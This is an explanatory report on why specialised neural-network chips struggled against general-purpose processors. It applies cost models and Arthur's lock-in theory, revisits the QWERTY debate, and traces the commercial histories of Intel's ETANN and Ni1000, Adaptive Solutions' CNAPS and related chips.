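Thompson and Spanuth argue that the cycle has now gone into reverse. Slower progress gives people less reason to replace their computers, and Intel's chief executive said in 2016 that people were doing so every five to six years instead of every four. Some users also move to specialised chips. Both changes leave less money for the next generation of ordinary processors, even though each generation costs more to develop and make. The price of an advanced factory rose by 11% a year for 25 years, to about $7 billion, while the chip market grew by 5% a year. The number of companies making the most advanced chips fell from 25 in 2002–2003 to four by 2016, and one of those four dropped out in 2018.

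This is a plausible account of the pressure on Intel, but the model does not demonstrate it. Thompson and Spanuth use a fixed improvement rate in their formula, so ordinary processors do not improve more slowly in the model when buyers leave. They also treat the two kinds of chip as rivals, but The Next Platform's *The Era of General Purpose Computers is Ending*, a press account of their paper, points out that manufacturers can combine both on one chip. Nvidia had already done something similar by adding neural-network circuits, called Tensor Cores, to its GPUs. Buyers who wanted those GPUs for scientific simulations therefore also helped pay for neural-network hardware.

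### When software and energy count as well as speed

Prytkova and Vannuccini object that buyers want energy efficiency and flexibility (the range of software a chip can run) as well as speed. Until about 2010, smaller transistors improved speed and energy efficiency without reducing flexibility. Since then, designers have had to trade these qualities off against each other, because the circuits that make a processor flexible take up space and energy that a specialised chip can use for arithmetic.

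The model has two chips, which can stand for an ordinary processor and a neural-network chip. Each chip's value is its efficiency (calculations per second per watt) multiplied by the share of all software it can run. That share consists of the programs written for the chip, plus the fraction of the other chip's programs that it can also run.

In one example, 90% of software is written for the ordinary processor and 10% for the neural chip. The ordinary processor can also run 30% of the neural chip's software, so it can run 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.93 of all software. The neural chip can run only 5% of the ordinary processor's software, so it can run 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.145 of the total. To be worth as much as the ordinary processor, the neural chip must be 0.93 / 0.145 ≈ 6.4 times as efficient. If its own software grows to 20% of the total and it can run 10% of the rest, it needs to be only about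 3.1 times as efficient, so the software changes help it about as much as doubling its efficiency would.

A chip maker can get this effect by writing more programs for its own chip or by changing the chip to run a competitor's programs. Intel did the second when it added instructions for neural networks to its ordinary processors.

Buyers also differ in the kinds of computation they need. Prytkova and Vannuccini place them evenly along a line, with an ideal customer for each chip at either end, and let d stand for how much a buyer dislikes a poor match. Once the two companies have set their most profitable prices, the ordinary processor's share of the market is:

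share = 1/2 + (value of the ordinary processor − value of the neural chip) / 6d

Suppose the ordinary processor's efficiency is 1 and the neural chip's is 3. With the first set of software figures, the neural chip's value is 0.435 and the ordinary processor's is 0.93. If d is 0.5, the ordinary processor gets about 67% of the market. If buyers care less about a good match, so that d is 0.2, it gets 91%. With the second set of software figures and d back at 0.5, the two chips split the market almost equally, although neither has become more efficient.

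Prytkova and Vannuccini describe two possible futures. If buyers have very different needs, the market splits into submarkets, each with its own chip. If most buyers need a mixture of computations, a single platform chip that combines several kinds of processor can win most of them and spread its design cost over huge sales. They think the platform chip is more likely, because algorithms change faster than hardware and an overly specialised chip may soon be obsolete. They also expect cloud companies to prefer dedicated chips, and makers of phones and laptops to prefer combined ones.

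Both outcomes have come about, roughly where Thompson and Spanuth expected. By their count, ordinary processor circuits already took up less than 20% of an iPhone's main chip in 2018, sharing it with graphics and neural-network circuits. In data centres, accelerators remain separate products. HCLTech, which sells chip-design services, describes an Amazon machine with 144 of Amazon's Trainium3 accelerators in *Generative AI and custom silicon*.

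The model is less useful for explaining how the market got there. In it, each buyer chooses exactly one chip, whereas a data centre buys both kinds. The amount of software for each chip is also fixed in advance, so a popular chip does not attract more programmers, which removes the feedback that makes early sales so valuable. The model has no variable for cost. A company stays out of the market if it expects to lose money, so the model leaves out the hardest question for a new neural chip, which is whether it can cover its costs.

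### What a new chip costs now

Design costs have risen a great deal since 2018, but estimates vary by more than a factor of ten. TrendForce's *TSMC’s 2nm Wafers Rumored to Soar to $30K Per Unit* (2025) repeats a Taiwanese newspaper's figure of $725 million for developing one chip with the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC's newest process. This is probably not an independent estimate, since Tom's Hardware's *Firm Estimates a 2nm Chip Now Costs $725 Million to Design* attributes the same number to the consulting firm International Business Strategies (IBS). About $314 million of the total is for software and $154 million is for checking that the design works.

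There are good reasons to treat $725 million as an upper limit. According to TechSpot's *A 2nm-capable wafer fab will come with a $28 billion tag*, it applies to a company with no existing designs to reuse. Semiconductor Engineering's *What Will That Chip Cost* notes that if a 2018 IBS figure of $542 million for a chip on the earlier 5-nanometre process were true, only two or three such chips would exist. SemiAnalysis' *The Dark Side of the Semiconductor* reports that several start-ups the firm worked with had made chips on the 7-nanometre process, one generation older still, for $50 million to $75 million, including software. Design mistakes are still expensive because they mean paying for new masks, which are used to print the chip, and HCLTech says that one set for a 3-nanometre chip can cost over $20 million.

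Thompson and Spanuth's formula depends on the fixed cost relative to the variable cost, and the variable cost has risen too. SemiMedia reports an IBS estimate that an Apple chip costs $50 to make on the 3-nanometre process and will cost $85 on the next one, though Tom's Hardware's *Firm predicts it will cost $28 billion to build a 2nm fab* calls IBS's per-chip estimate a little dramatic. Large AI accelerators cost far more to make. A $30,000 wafer, the disc of silicon on which a factory prints chips, holds about sixty chips of the largest printable size, or $500 each before counting defects, memory and packaging.

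The table applies the formula to these costs, assuming that ordinary processors still improve by 8% a year.

| Fixed cost | Variable cost | Chips needed for a 10-fold speed-up | Chips needed for a 2-fold speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 million (Thompson and Spanuth) | $50 | 27,000 | 81,000 |
| $50–75 million (SemiAnalysis) | $50 | 45,000–68,000 | 135,000–203,000 |
| $725 million (IBS), phone-sized chip | $85 | 384,000 | 1.2 million |
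| $725 million (IBS), large accelerator | $500 | 65,000 | 196,000 |

A company that sells large, expensive chips in the hundreds of thousands can therefore manage even the highest design cost, but that cost is prohibitive for a small company whose chip has a few thousand buyers. The formula also understates the small company's difficulty, because it allows decades for the chip to pay off, and actual schedules are much shorter. According to HCLTech, Meta announced in March 2026 four new generations of its own AI chip, planned at six-month intervals. A company that replaces its designs so quickly has to recover the fixed cost of each one in a few years at most.

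Thompson and Spanuth expected specialised chips to rely mainly on older, cheaper manufacturing processes, and so to contribute little to the cost of new factories. By 2025 this was no longer true of the largest buyers. TrendForce lists Nvidia and Broadcom among the early customers for TSMC's newest process and says the big cloud companies will follow by 2027. TechSpot reports that a factory that can run such a process costs about $28 billion, four times Thompson and Spanuth's figure. AI hardware customers now help pay for these factories.

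## Can a market settle on a worse technology and stay there?

Sales fund better chips and better chips bring more sales, so this cycle alone can preserve an early lead. Economists say a technology has increasing returns when it becomes more attractive as more people adopt it. If neural-network hardware lost to sequential processors in this way, its weak sales are little evidence of how good it could have been. But buyers may instead have stayed away because the chips were less useful to them, in which case more investment might have been wasted.

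The economist W. Brian Arthur built the standard model of how an early lead can decide the outcome. He published it in a journal in 1989, but *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) already contained the main results. The 1989 article has more than 13,000 citations, according to Page's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In*.

### Arthur's model

Two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one. Buyers arrive one at a time in random order, and half of them naturally prefer A while the other half prefer B. Each buyer takes whichever technology is worth more to them at that moment and keeps it for good. Each purchase makes the chosen technology more valuable to later buyers.

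Suppose an A-fan values A at 100 and B at 80 before anyone has bought either, a B-fan has the opposite values, and each purchase adds 2. Once n_A people have bought A and n_B have bought B, an A-fan can choose between:

- A, worth 100 + 2n_A
- B, worth 80 + 2n_B

B is worth more when 80 + 2n_B > 100 + 2n_A, which means n_B − n_A > 20 / 2 = 10. In general, buyers abandon their own preference when

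lead of the other technology > taste gap / gain per adopter

A-fans and B-fans therefore both start buying the rival technology once it leads by 11. After that, everyone buys the leader and each sale adds to its lead, so the market is locked in.

Until then, the lead moves up or down by one with each buyer, like the winnings of a gambler betting on coin tosses. It is certain to reach 11 eventually, because eleven buyers in a row who prefer the leading technology are always enough to lock the market. Any eleven buyers have at least a 1 in 2,048 chance of being such a run, so with an endless supply of buyers, the chance of never getting one is zero. Lock-in takes an average of 11 × 11 = 121 buyers. A and B are equally likely to win, and someone who knew everything about the buyers except their order could not predict which one would.

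The winner can also be the worse technology. Suppose A-fans feel more strongly and value A at 120 and B at 80, while B-fans still value A at 80 and B at 100. The average buyer starts out valuing A at 100 and B at 90, so buyers as a group would be better off if everyone had A. A-fans keep buying A until B leads by 21, but B-fans still start buying A when A leads by 11. In a fair coin-tossing game, the chance of reaching one limit first is the distance to the other limit divided by the sum of both distances. A therefore wins with probability 21 / (21 + 11), or about 66%, and B takes the whole market about one time in three.

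This result requires increasing returns. If past sales made no difference, each group would keep buying its favourite and the market would split about evenly. Arthur showed that two technologies can also share a market if their gains from adoption eventually level off.

To keep the model simple, he assumed that buyers cannot wait, that they ignore what later buyers will do, and that nobody owns either technology or can change its price. His critics focused on what happens when these assumptions are dropped.

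### Was the typewriter keyboard a mistake?

The best-known example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard, which *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) made famous among economists. Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, rearranged the keys of his typewriter to stop its metal typebars from jamming, and the arms maker Remington began producing the machine in 1873. By 1880 there were only about 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States. Engineers soon found ways to build typewriters without typebars, and some of these had a more sensible keyboard, with ten letters in the main row that could spell over 70% of English words. But between 1895 and 1905 the makers of these machines began to offer QWERTY as well.

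David gives three reasons why QWERTY prevailed. First, a typewriter was useful only with a typist who knew its keyboard, and touch typing had first developed on Remington's machines. Second, as offices bought more QWERTY machines, typists had more reason to learn QWERTY, which made it easier for those offices to find typists. Third, manufacturers adapted to typists because they could change their keyboards cheaply, while typists could not easily unlearn theirs. David concluded that the industry had standardised on "the wrong system". His main evidence was a keyboard that August Dvorak patented in 1932. In US Navy experiments during the 1940s, the extra speed of typists who switched to it reportedly repaid the cost of retraining within ten days.

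Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, two economists who doubted that markets make such mistakes, tracked down the Navy report. Their 1990 paper, *The Fable of the Keys*, concluded that QWERTY is about as good as any alternative, and *Typing Errors* (1996), their article in Reason, described the evidence for general readers. Fourteen Navy typists had retrained on Dvorak's keyboard and improved from 32 to 56 words a minute, or 75%. Eighteen others had taken further training on QWERTY and improved by 28%. But the report does not explain how either group was chosen, and it compares the first test with the last for Dvorak but the average of the first four tests with the average of the last four for QWERTY. Liebowitz and Margolis calculated that averaging the early tests had cut the measured QWERTY gain almost in half. Doubling it to 56% would still leave Dvorak ahead, but averaging the last four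 tests also lowered the QWERTY result, by an unknown amount. According to a later investigator, Earle Strong, Dvorak had run the experiment himself.

Strong's own test, for the US General Services Administration in the 1950s, favoured QWERTY. Ten typists needed well over 25 days of training, at four hours a day, to type as fast on Dvorak's keyboard as they had on QWERTY. They then continued training alongside ten QWERTY typists of similar skill, who improved faster. This is good evidence against retraining experienced typists, which was the decision facing the government, but weaker evidence about which keyboard a beginner should learn, because all the typists had learned QWERTY first. The ergonomic studies that Liebowitz and Margolis cite found a difference between the keyboards of a few percent at most.

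QWERTY may therefore owe its position to history without being much worse than the alternatives. In *Separating Myth from Probability*, Kay (2011) used probability theory and computer searches to test several stories about the keyboard's origins and found strong support for the view that particular historical circumstances had shaped it. Even Sholes was not sure he had found the best layout, and Smithsonian Magazine's *Why Do Keyboards Have the QWERTY Layout* reports that he applied for a patent on a different one in 1889. None of this evidence shows the large, easily recovered loss that David described.

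### Three degrees of path dependence

A process is path dependent if its outcome depends on the order of earlier events as well as on the merits of the options. Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, distinguish three degrees of it:

- First degree: an early choice has lasting effects but does no harm. If two video formats are equally good, chance may decide which one everybody uses.
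- Second degree: the choice turns out to be worse than an alternative, but nobody could have known this at the time. People may regret it, but they did not make an avoidable error.
- Third degree: people knew enough to see that another choice was better, and they had a workable way to get it, but they did not take it.

They consider only the third degree a market failure, and they had found no convincing example of it. They argue that other writers made it seem common by citing evidence of the milder degrees.

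Their own case study is the video recorder. Sony's Betamax had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. The rival VHS format used a larger cassette that held more tape, and the VHS machines RCA began selling in 1977 could record for four hours, compared with two for Betamax. VHS was outselling Betamax within months, and by 1984 every manufacturer except Sony had adopted it. Betamax lost despite its early lead, although most households had not yet bought either kind of recorder when VHS overtook it.

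If researchers in 1990 had no way of knowing that large neural networks would work well, buying ordinary processors would have been a second-degree case, however harmful the delay. David (2000), in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’*, also separates path dependence from inefficiency, and says he introduced the idea to bring history into economics. Machine intelligence can be delayed without a market failure, so a forecaster has to take second-degree cases as seriously as market failures.

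### Can the owner of a better technology buy its way in?

Liebowitz and Margolis also argue that somebody can usually make money by ending harmful lock-in. They use another of Arthur's examples, in which all buyers are alike. A is worth 10 to each of its first ten buyers, 11 to each of the next ten, and so on. B starts at only 4 but rises by 3 with every ten buyers. The first buyer chooses A, and so does everyone after that. Yet 100 buyers would get a total of 1,750 from B and only 1,450 from A. (Liebowitz and Margolis give 2,090 for B, which is the total for 110 buyers.)

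Now suppose a company owns B. It can pay the first ten buyers slightly more than 6 each to choose B, the next ten slightly more than 3, and the ten after that a token amount. This costs a little over 90. Every later buyer gets at least 13 from B but only 10 from A, because nobody has bought A. The company can charge them almost the full difference, which totals 840 over the remaining seventy buyers. Liebowitz and Margolis compare such a company to a landowner who attracts the first firms to a new district with low rents and earns the money back once the district is thriving. A's owner could respond with its own subsidies, but it has less to gain from winning.

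In *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!*, David (1999) calls this reasoning circular. It amounts to saying that markets cannot fail because, if they did, someone would profit by correcting them. A change that would benefit everyone together may not be profitable for anyone acting alone. For example, an employer who paid to retrain typists could lose them to another firm, which would get the faster typing without paying for the training. Dvorak's patent did not let him collect the benefits that his keyboard might bring to every office that hired a retrained typist.

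The owner also has to know that B's value will rise, and convince investors of it while B is worth 4 and A is worth 10. A patent may expire before the later buyers arrive. Liebowitz and Margolis accept that the owner won't capture all the gains, but reply that the owner of a much better technology can afford to lose some of them. That reply is convincing when the advantage is large and obvious, but much less so for a neural chip in 1990, when even investors in the field thought they might be too early.

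Evidence from other markets does not settle the question. *Battle of the Keys* (Jane Takes On History, 2021) describes a 2009 study in which Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan set up laboratory markets, none of which stayed with an inferior product. But laboratory markets cannot reproduce decades of accumulated software and training. Railways are a closer comparison, since a track gauge is more useful when neighbouring lines share it. *Lock-In, Path Dependence, and Efficiency* (Klein, 2010) quotes a review that places Douglas Puffert's history of track gauges between the two camps. The people involved lacked perfect foresight, but they understood that early adoption mattered and tried to lock in the gauge they preferred.

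### What holds a processor in place?

For processors, software is the closest equivalent to the typist's skill. Software companies prefer to write for the processor with the most users. Programmers also spend years learning to use a particular kind of machine, and a company that switches to another kind has to retrain them or hire new ones. Companies that want to leave Nvidia's software for AI chips now face the same problem. As with typewriters, it is often cheaper to adapt the hardware than the people, so a chip maker has good reason to make each new processor run the old programs.

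Factory experience also builds up with sales, but competing chips can share it, which weakens lock-in. Once a factory has learned to make smaller transistors for ordinary processors, it can use them in a neural chip. Suppose that each sale adds 2 to the value of the chip sold and 1 to the value of its rival. Each sale of lead then gives the leader an advantage of only 2 − 1 = 1, so buyers who prefer one chip by 20 switch only when the other leads by more than 20 sales, instead of more than 10. If sales helped both chips equally, no lead would make these buyers switch. Software written for a sequential processor helps a neural chip very little, so software is the stronger source of lock-in.

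Processors also differ from the technologies in Arthur's model because owners replace them every few years and can buy an accelerator without giving up their CPU. Customers can therefore choose a different chip at each replacement. But they usually keep their programs when they replace a computer, so the new machine has to run them.

### How can lock-in end?

A new use can move a market off a worse technology if the new technology is far better for that use. In the first example, if A leads by 1,000 sales, its past adoption gives it an advantage of 2,000. A buyer with a taste gap of 20 in B's favor will still not buy B, but one with a gap of 2,001 will. New users may also have no old programs to give up. Computer games were such a use for parallel chips.

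The incumbent may also stop improving. Suppose A's gains from past sales stop at 15 when nobody is buying B. A B-fan then values A at 80 + 15 = 95 and B at 100, so goes back to buying B. If the gains stop only at 30, A is worth 110 to the same buyer, and B needs another 10 to match it. Ordinary processors were closer to this second case when their progress slowed after 2005, because they already had decades of software. A rival still needed a use of its own or someone to pay for its development.

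A single large buyer can provide that money. In the example with identical buyers, a company that needs 100 units can accept poor value from the first few units of B because it also benefits from the later ones. It compares 1,750 with 1,450 and chooses B without a subsidy. B is the better choice for any company that needs more than 70 units, or more than 120 if fifty other buyers have already improved A. For processors, such a buyer needs enough chips to spread the fixed cost of the design, and enough control over its own software to move it to the new chip. Google met both conditions when it developed its Tensor Processing Unit.

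Governments can subsidise the weaker technology, but Arthur warns that it is hard to get the amount right. Suppose A leads by 50 in the first example. It is then worth 80 more than B to a B-fan and 120 more to an A-fan. If the government pays each buyer of B a subsidy of 70, everyone still buys A. At 90 the B-fans buy B, and at 130 everyone does, which puts A in danger of disappearing instead. To keep both in use, the government has to set the subsidy between 80 and 120, and those limits change with every sale.

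### What would show that the market made a mistake?

David and his critics disagree about who has to prove their case. Liebowitz and Margolis want proof of a better alternative that people could actually have chosen. David asks why the sceptics may assume that markets come close to the best outcome without proving it. For a particular chip, it is more useful to ask what evidence would tell the two possibilities apart. A convincing case that buyers in 1990 were harmfully locked in to sequential processors would need to show four things:

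- A neural chip did useful work better for its price, in tests that its maker did not run and that gave both kinds of chip comparable software.
- The gain, including the benefit to later users, was larger than the cost of new programs and training.
- Buyers or investors knew this at the time, or could have found out at reasonable cost.
- There was a practical way to make the change, and something identifiable prevented it, such as a developer's inability to collect from the people who would benefit.

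Low sales of neural chips could mean that customers made a sound choice or that lock-in kept them on older technology. If customers tried the chips on suitable tasks and found them no better, that would suggest a sound choice. So would the chips' failure among customers who had no old software to protect, because lock-in would not explain their decision.

The hardest part is working out how good the losing technology would have become. Arthur suggests that steam cars might have been better than petrol cars if engineers had developed them as fully. Liebowitz and Margolis reply that nobody can prove or disprove such a claim, because it depends on what people would have learned from work they never did. We know more about neural hardware, because the investment eventually came and AI accelerators improved enormously. But those accelerators used later manufacturing processes and ran networks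 that nobody knew how to train in 1990. Their success shows that the technology had great potential, but not that buyers in 1990 could have recognised it. Showing that buyers could have done so would take evidence from the period, such as independent speed tests, results from customer trials and investors' stated reasons for refusing funding.

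## What happened to the neural-network chips of the 1980s and 1990s?

Between 1989 and the mid-1990s, Intel, Siemens, IBM and several small companies built chips for neural networks. Some were far faster at this work than any workstation, and a few customers bought them. But Intel soon left the business, and the two small companies that depended most on such chips, Nestor and Adaptive Solutions, lost money and came to rely on other products.

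### Intel's analog chip

Intel's first neural chip grew out of a recruiting trip to Caltech in the winter of 1987–88, when two Intel employees talked about neural networks with Carver Mead, the pioneer of neuromorphic chips. The Computer History Museum quotes one of them, who remembered that on the flight home his colleague Bruce McCormick was "bubbling with ideas" for building networks out of Intel's memory technology. In 1989 Intel announced the 80170NX, or ETANN (electrically trainable analog neural network), which had 64 units and 10,240 weights.

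Intel's memory chips store data by trapping electric charge on a floating gate, a piece of silicon surrounded by insulation. The charge stays there when the power is off. ETANN used the amount of charge as a weight, and computed a layer like this:

1. Each input arrives as a voltage, with a larger number represented by a higher voltage.
2. At each connection, a small circuit turns the voltage into a current. The trapped charge controls the strength of the current, which is therefore proportional to the input times the weight. Each connection has two floating gates, and the difference between their charges can represent a negative weight.
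3. The currents for one unit flow into a shared wire, where they add up without any further circuitry.
4. A circuit at the end of the wire turns the total into the unit's output voltage.

The chip does not fetch weights from a separate memory, so it avoids the von Neumann bottleneck. WikiChip's *ETANN* reports that the chip uses only 1.5 watts on average.

The main drawback of analog circuits was imprecision. A digital circuit only has to distinguish a high voltage from a low one, so small imperfections do no harm. In an analog circuit, the voltage represents the number directly, so noise, temperature and differences between transistors all change the result. This is a particular problem for training, because the errors can be larger than the small adjustments made to the weights. Training ETANN also required a separate device connected to a PC. The chip could hold just over a hundredth of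 the weights in a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs.

Few people knew what to do with Intel's first neural-network chip. The museum mentions one attempt to use it in a missile's guidance system and quotes the columnist John C. Dvorak, who wrote that "nobody at Intel knows what to make of this thing." In a passage reprinted in The Chip Letter's *John C. Dvorak on Intel's First Neural Network Chip*, Dvorak joked about predicting horse races but told readers that something big lay beneath the surface.

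Bell Labs researchers also used analog circuits for multiplication in ANNA, a chip they built in the early 1990s and used to read characters. It was a research chip, so its history is weak evidence of what customers would have bought.

### A digital alternative

Dan Hammerstrom founded Adaptive Solutions in Oregon in 1988 to build a digital neural computer, CNAPS. Hammerstrom and Tahara (1991) argued in *CNAPS* that digital chips were easier to manufacture than analog ones, more precise and easier to connect to other equipment. They had a commercial interest in this argument because they were selling a rival to Intel's analog chip, ETANN, but Intel's next neural chip was also digital.

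Each CNAPS chip contained 64 simple processors running at 25 MHz, with 4,096 bytes of memory apiece. The factory printed 80 on every chip, so up to 16 could be faulty. All the processors carried out the same instruction at the same time. To compute a layer, each one held the weights of one unit. The chip broadcast the inputs one at a time, and every processor multiplied the input by its own weight and added the product to a running total. The small layer from the start of this report, with inputs 2, 1 and 3, would have taken three steps:

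| Input broadcast | Total in processor A (weights 0.5, −1, 2) | Total in processor B (weights 1, 3, −2) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 | 2 + 3 = 5 |
| 3 | 0 + 6 = 6 | 5 − 6 = −1 |

With enough processors, a layer of 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs would take about 1,000 steps for its million multiplications.

CNAPS could also train networks on the chip, as McCartor described in *Back Propagation Implementation on the Adaptive Solutions CNAPS Neurocomputer Chip*. Training sends errors backwards through the network, so a hidden unit (one between the inputs and the outputs) needs the weights on its outgoing connections. CNAPS stored those weights with the receiving units, so McCartor kept a second copy of the output layer's weights with the hidden units and updated both copies identically. The chip used 16-bit whole numbers, which he scaled to represent weights between −8 and +8.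 He reported that networks trained this way did about as well as those trained with the more precise arithmetic of ordinary computers.

In McCartor's test, eight simulated chips updated 2.4 billion weights a second, compared with 34,000 for a Sun 3 workstation and 40 million for a Connection Machine with 65,536 processors. The network suited the hardware unusually well. It had 500 hidden units and 12 output units, one for each of the 512 processors, and the weights filled 93% of the memory of each hidden unit's processor. On NetTalk, a smaller network that learns to pronounce English text, Hammerstrom and Tahara reported 183 million updates a second for one chip, about 60% of McCartor's rate per chip.

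The company's advertising claimed a much larger advantage for CNAPS on NetTalk. Haynes (1991), in *Adaptive Solutions Announces CNAPS System*, said that CNAPS could train NetTalk in six seconds, while a Sun SPARC workstation took more than four hours. The six-second figure is plausible, because NetTalk has 14,656 weights and training it on 76,700 examples takes 1.12 billion updates, or about six seconds at 183 million a second. The four-hour figure is harder to believe. It implies fewer than 80,000 updates a second, so a 20-MIPS workstation would have used about 250 instructions for each update, even though an update takes only three multiplications and some additions. The workstation was probably running a very inefficient program.

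Haynes also gave a more useful comparison, between CNAPS and a neural coprocessor from the rival company HNC. The $55,000 CNAPS system, with 256 processors, could process up to 5.12 billion connections a second when running a trained network. The HNC coprocessor reached 25 million. On these figures CNAPS was about 200 times as fast, a large advantage even if the manufacturer chose a test that favored its own system.

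Siemens built a digital machine, SYNAPSE-1, from chips called MA16. Each MA16 did 16 multiplications per clock cycle. The prototype processed about five billion connections a second, close to the peak speed of CNAPS. A later version put four MA16 chips on a PC board, but a stand-alone product would still have needed many supporting chips.

### Moravec's trial of the Connection Machine

Programs less regular than a neural network gained much less from parallel hardware. Moravec found this in 1992 during a sabbatical at Thinking Machines, which made the Connection Machine. In the commentary that Hanson opened, Moravec described trying to run a robot-mapping program on a CM-2 with 4,096 small processors connected in a grid.

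Moravec's program combined sensor readings with a map of the robot's surroundings. Each had its own grid, and the program repeatedly lined up the two grids in different positions. This meant moving data between distant processors, which the CM-2 did slowly. He tried half a dozen approaches but never got more than about 40 MIPS of useful work out of the machine. The Sparc-2 workstation on his desk ran at 20 MIPS, so he concluded that two of those would be cheaper and more convenient.

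Thinking Machines' next model, the CM-5, had better connections between its processors, but even the smallest version cost a few million dollars. Moravec wrote that other users had similar experiences with the CM-2, and that the CM-2s in AI laboratories got very little use. The laboratories had received them for free, so price does not explain the low use.

Moravec's trial is weaker evidence about neural chips, because his program was not a neural network. But it shows that judging a parallel machine by its peak speed was risky. A customer with an unusual task might have to spend months rewriting software to find out whether the machine would help.

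### Chips that compared patterns

Intel developed its second neural chip, the Ni1000, with Nestor, a Rhode Island company that had worked on neural networks since the 1970s. Tech Monitor, a computer-industry news service, reported that US military agencies contributed $1.6 million. The news service wrote that the chip might finally make neural networks more than "a lab curiosity with the odd exotic application".

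*A 40,000 Pattern/sec Recognition Accelerator with Learning Capability* (Park, Buckmann and colleagues, 1993) described the design of the Ni1000, which stored up to 1,024 example patterns, each a list of 256 small numbers. When a new pattern arrived, more than 500 parallel circuits measured its distance from each example by adding up the differences between corresponding numbers. If the new pattern began with 3 and 7 and a stored one began with 5 and 6, the first two numbers would add 2 + 1 = 3 to the distance. The nearest examples counted most towards the category the chip assigned. A small processor on the chip handled learning, so the chip could add new examples without an outside computer.

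Park and colleagues expected the chip to classify 40,000 patterns a second at 40 MHz. But Pen-Based Computing's *Nestor Previews PCI 4000 Recognition Accelerator* (1995) describes chips running at 16.5 MHz and classifying just over 10,000 patterns a second. Nestor needed four of them on a board to reach the speed the designers had expected from one.

By then Intel had decided to leave the business. It gave Nestor sole rights to the Ni1000 in 1994 but continued to manufacture the chip. Tech Monitor reported that Nestor would charge $500 to $1,000 per chip and had never made a profit in 19 years. According to Pen-Based Computing's *Nestor's Neural Recognition in Silicon* (1994), Nestor also charged software developers $9,955 to join a partnership programme with technical support and discounts. Because it was trying to establish a new technology, Nestor might have done better to pay its first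 developers, as Liebowitz and Margolis suggest a technology's owner should do with early buyers.

Nestor sold little hardware. According to its *Form 10Q*, physical products brought in $62,526 of its $1.14 million revenue in the last quarter of 1995. If that $62,526 had all come from Ni1000 chips at $500 each, Nestor would have sold 125 of them. Even if it had sold a thousand, the military's $1.6 million alone would have come to $1,600 per chip, more than the highest price Nestor planned to charge.

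IBM's ZISC ("zero instruction set computer") also compared inputs with stored examples. Laser Focus World's *Silicon neural networks learn as they compute* traces it to a partnership formed in 1994 between IBM in Paris and the Californian company Neuroptics Technologies. Neuroptics wanted a network that could grow without slowing down and did not need complicated programming.

### How Adaptive Solutions ran out of customers

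Tech Monitor reported in 1991 that the company making Adaptive Solutions' CNAPS chips had gone out of business, which delayed the launch by some weeks. About two years later, Adaptive Solutions introduced a smaller system for $35,000. That was $20,000 less than the original, but the price per processor rose from about $215 to $547. Tech Monitor noted that Adaptive Solutions was now describing CNAPS as a "massively parallel system" because neural networks had become less fashionable.

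Its best market was reading printed and handwritten text. Mitsubishi and Sharp had used the design to develop readers for Japanese characters. Scan-Optics, which made character-reading equipment, agreed to build boards with 512 CNAPS processors into its machines, in a deal that Tech Monitor said could be worth $2.5 million over two years. But a few such contracts made for very uneven sales:

| Quarter | Total revenue | Net loss |
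|---|---|---|
| April–June 1995 | $0.96 million | $2.18 million |
| January–March 1996 | $3.83 million | $0.55 million |
| April–June 1996 | $1.48 million | $2.91 million |
| January–March 1997 | $0.73 million | $0.28 million |

Adaptive Solutions lost money even in the strong quarter in early 1996. It blamed the drop that followed on weaker sales of a product called PowerShop and on two large equipment makers that had not placed further contracts (Adaptive Solutions, 1996). About $2 million of that quarter's loss was the one-time cost of reorganising the company.

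That June, Adaptive Solutions (1996) announced that it would lay off about 30 of its 51 employees and start supporting Intel's MMX, a set of parallel instructions for ordinary PC processors. It would also sell more complete systems for reading forms, which customers had previously had to build themselves around its components. It bought a stake in the French company Mimetics, which would adapt its character-reading software for CNAPS. Tech Monitor described Adaptive Solutions as "still in great need of applications".

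Adaptive Solutions' *Form 10-Q* (1997) reported that the company had lost $27.3 million since its founding. It had stopped developing its next processor and planned to move gradually from CNAPS to chips from Motorola and Intel. Motorola had bought the CNAPS architecture for a parallel chip of its own, so at least one large manufacturer thought the design was worth having. By early 1998, according to its *Form 10-Q* (1998), the company mainly sold data-entry systems, using a product line it had bought from Kodak. Of the $1.02 million in product revenue that quarter, $750,000 came from selling and licensing technology to Motorola.

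### Did ordinary chips overtake them?

The collapse of the Lisp machine market in the late 1980s is a clearer case of ordinary computers replacing specialised ones. Companies such as Symbolics built these machines for Lisp, the programming language most American AI researchers used. Their customers already had useful programs and wanted to run them faster. But general-purpose workstations soon ran Lisp well enough at a lower price, and customers could move most of their programs over.

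CNAPS started with a much larger advantage. If it was 200 times as fast as ordinary hardware in 1991, ordinary hardware that doubled in speed every eighteen months would have taken more than eleven years to catch up. Adaptive Solutions turned to Intel's processors after only five. Ordinary chips were still slower than CNAPS at running large neural networks, but they only had to be fast enough for the networks customers used.

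NetTalk shows how low that standard could be. At five instructions per weight, a 20-MIPS workstation could run the trained network about 270 times a second. The network processed one letter at a time, and people read aloud at around 15 letters a second, so a faster chip would have made no audible difference. Training was much slower, but a user who only needed to train a network once could leave the computer running overnight. Paying $55,000 to avoid the wait made sense only for someone who trained networks all the time.

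The neural network was also often only part of the job. Hammerstrom and Tahara reported that, for one second of speech, CNAPS took 100 milliseconds to break the sound down into frequencies and measure features such as pitch, and another 23 to run the neural network. Even an infinitely fast network would have cut the total by less than a fifth. The Ni1000 had a similar problem. Nestor and Intel claimed that it could read over 10,000 characters a second, but prototypes running Nestor's software read about 100 handwritten characters a second.

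### Weak demand or weak products?

Adaptive Solutions raised about $31 million from its shareholders, and government contracts helped pay for development. That was less than the roughly $40 million that one year's work on a mainstream chip might have cost, but it was enough to put a fast chip on the market, so the company did not fail simply because nobody would invest in neural hardware. Intel had far more money and its own factories, so a lack of capital can't explain why it also left the field, but an expectation of low sales could.

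There was demand for what the networks did. Westinghouse, for example, was using Nestor's character-reading software in new mail-sorting systems. In the last quarter of 1995, Nestor's revenue from licences and services was more than $1 million, about 17 times its revenue from physical products. These customers wanted machines that could read, and most evidently saw no need for a neural chip. The exceptions were those who had to read large numbers of forms quickly, such as Scan-Optics' customers.

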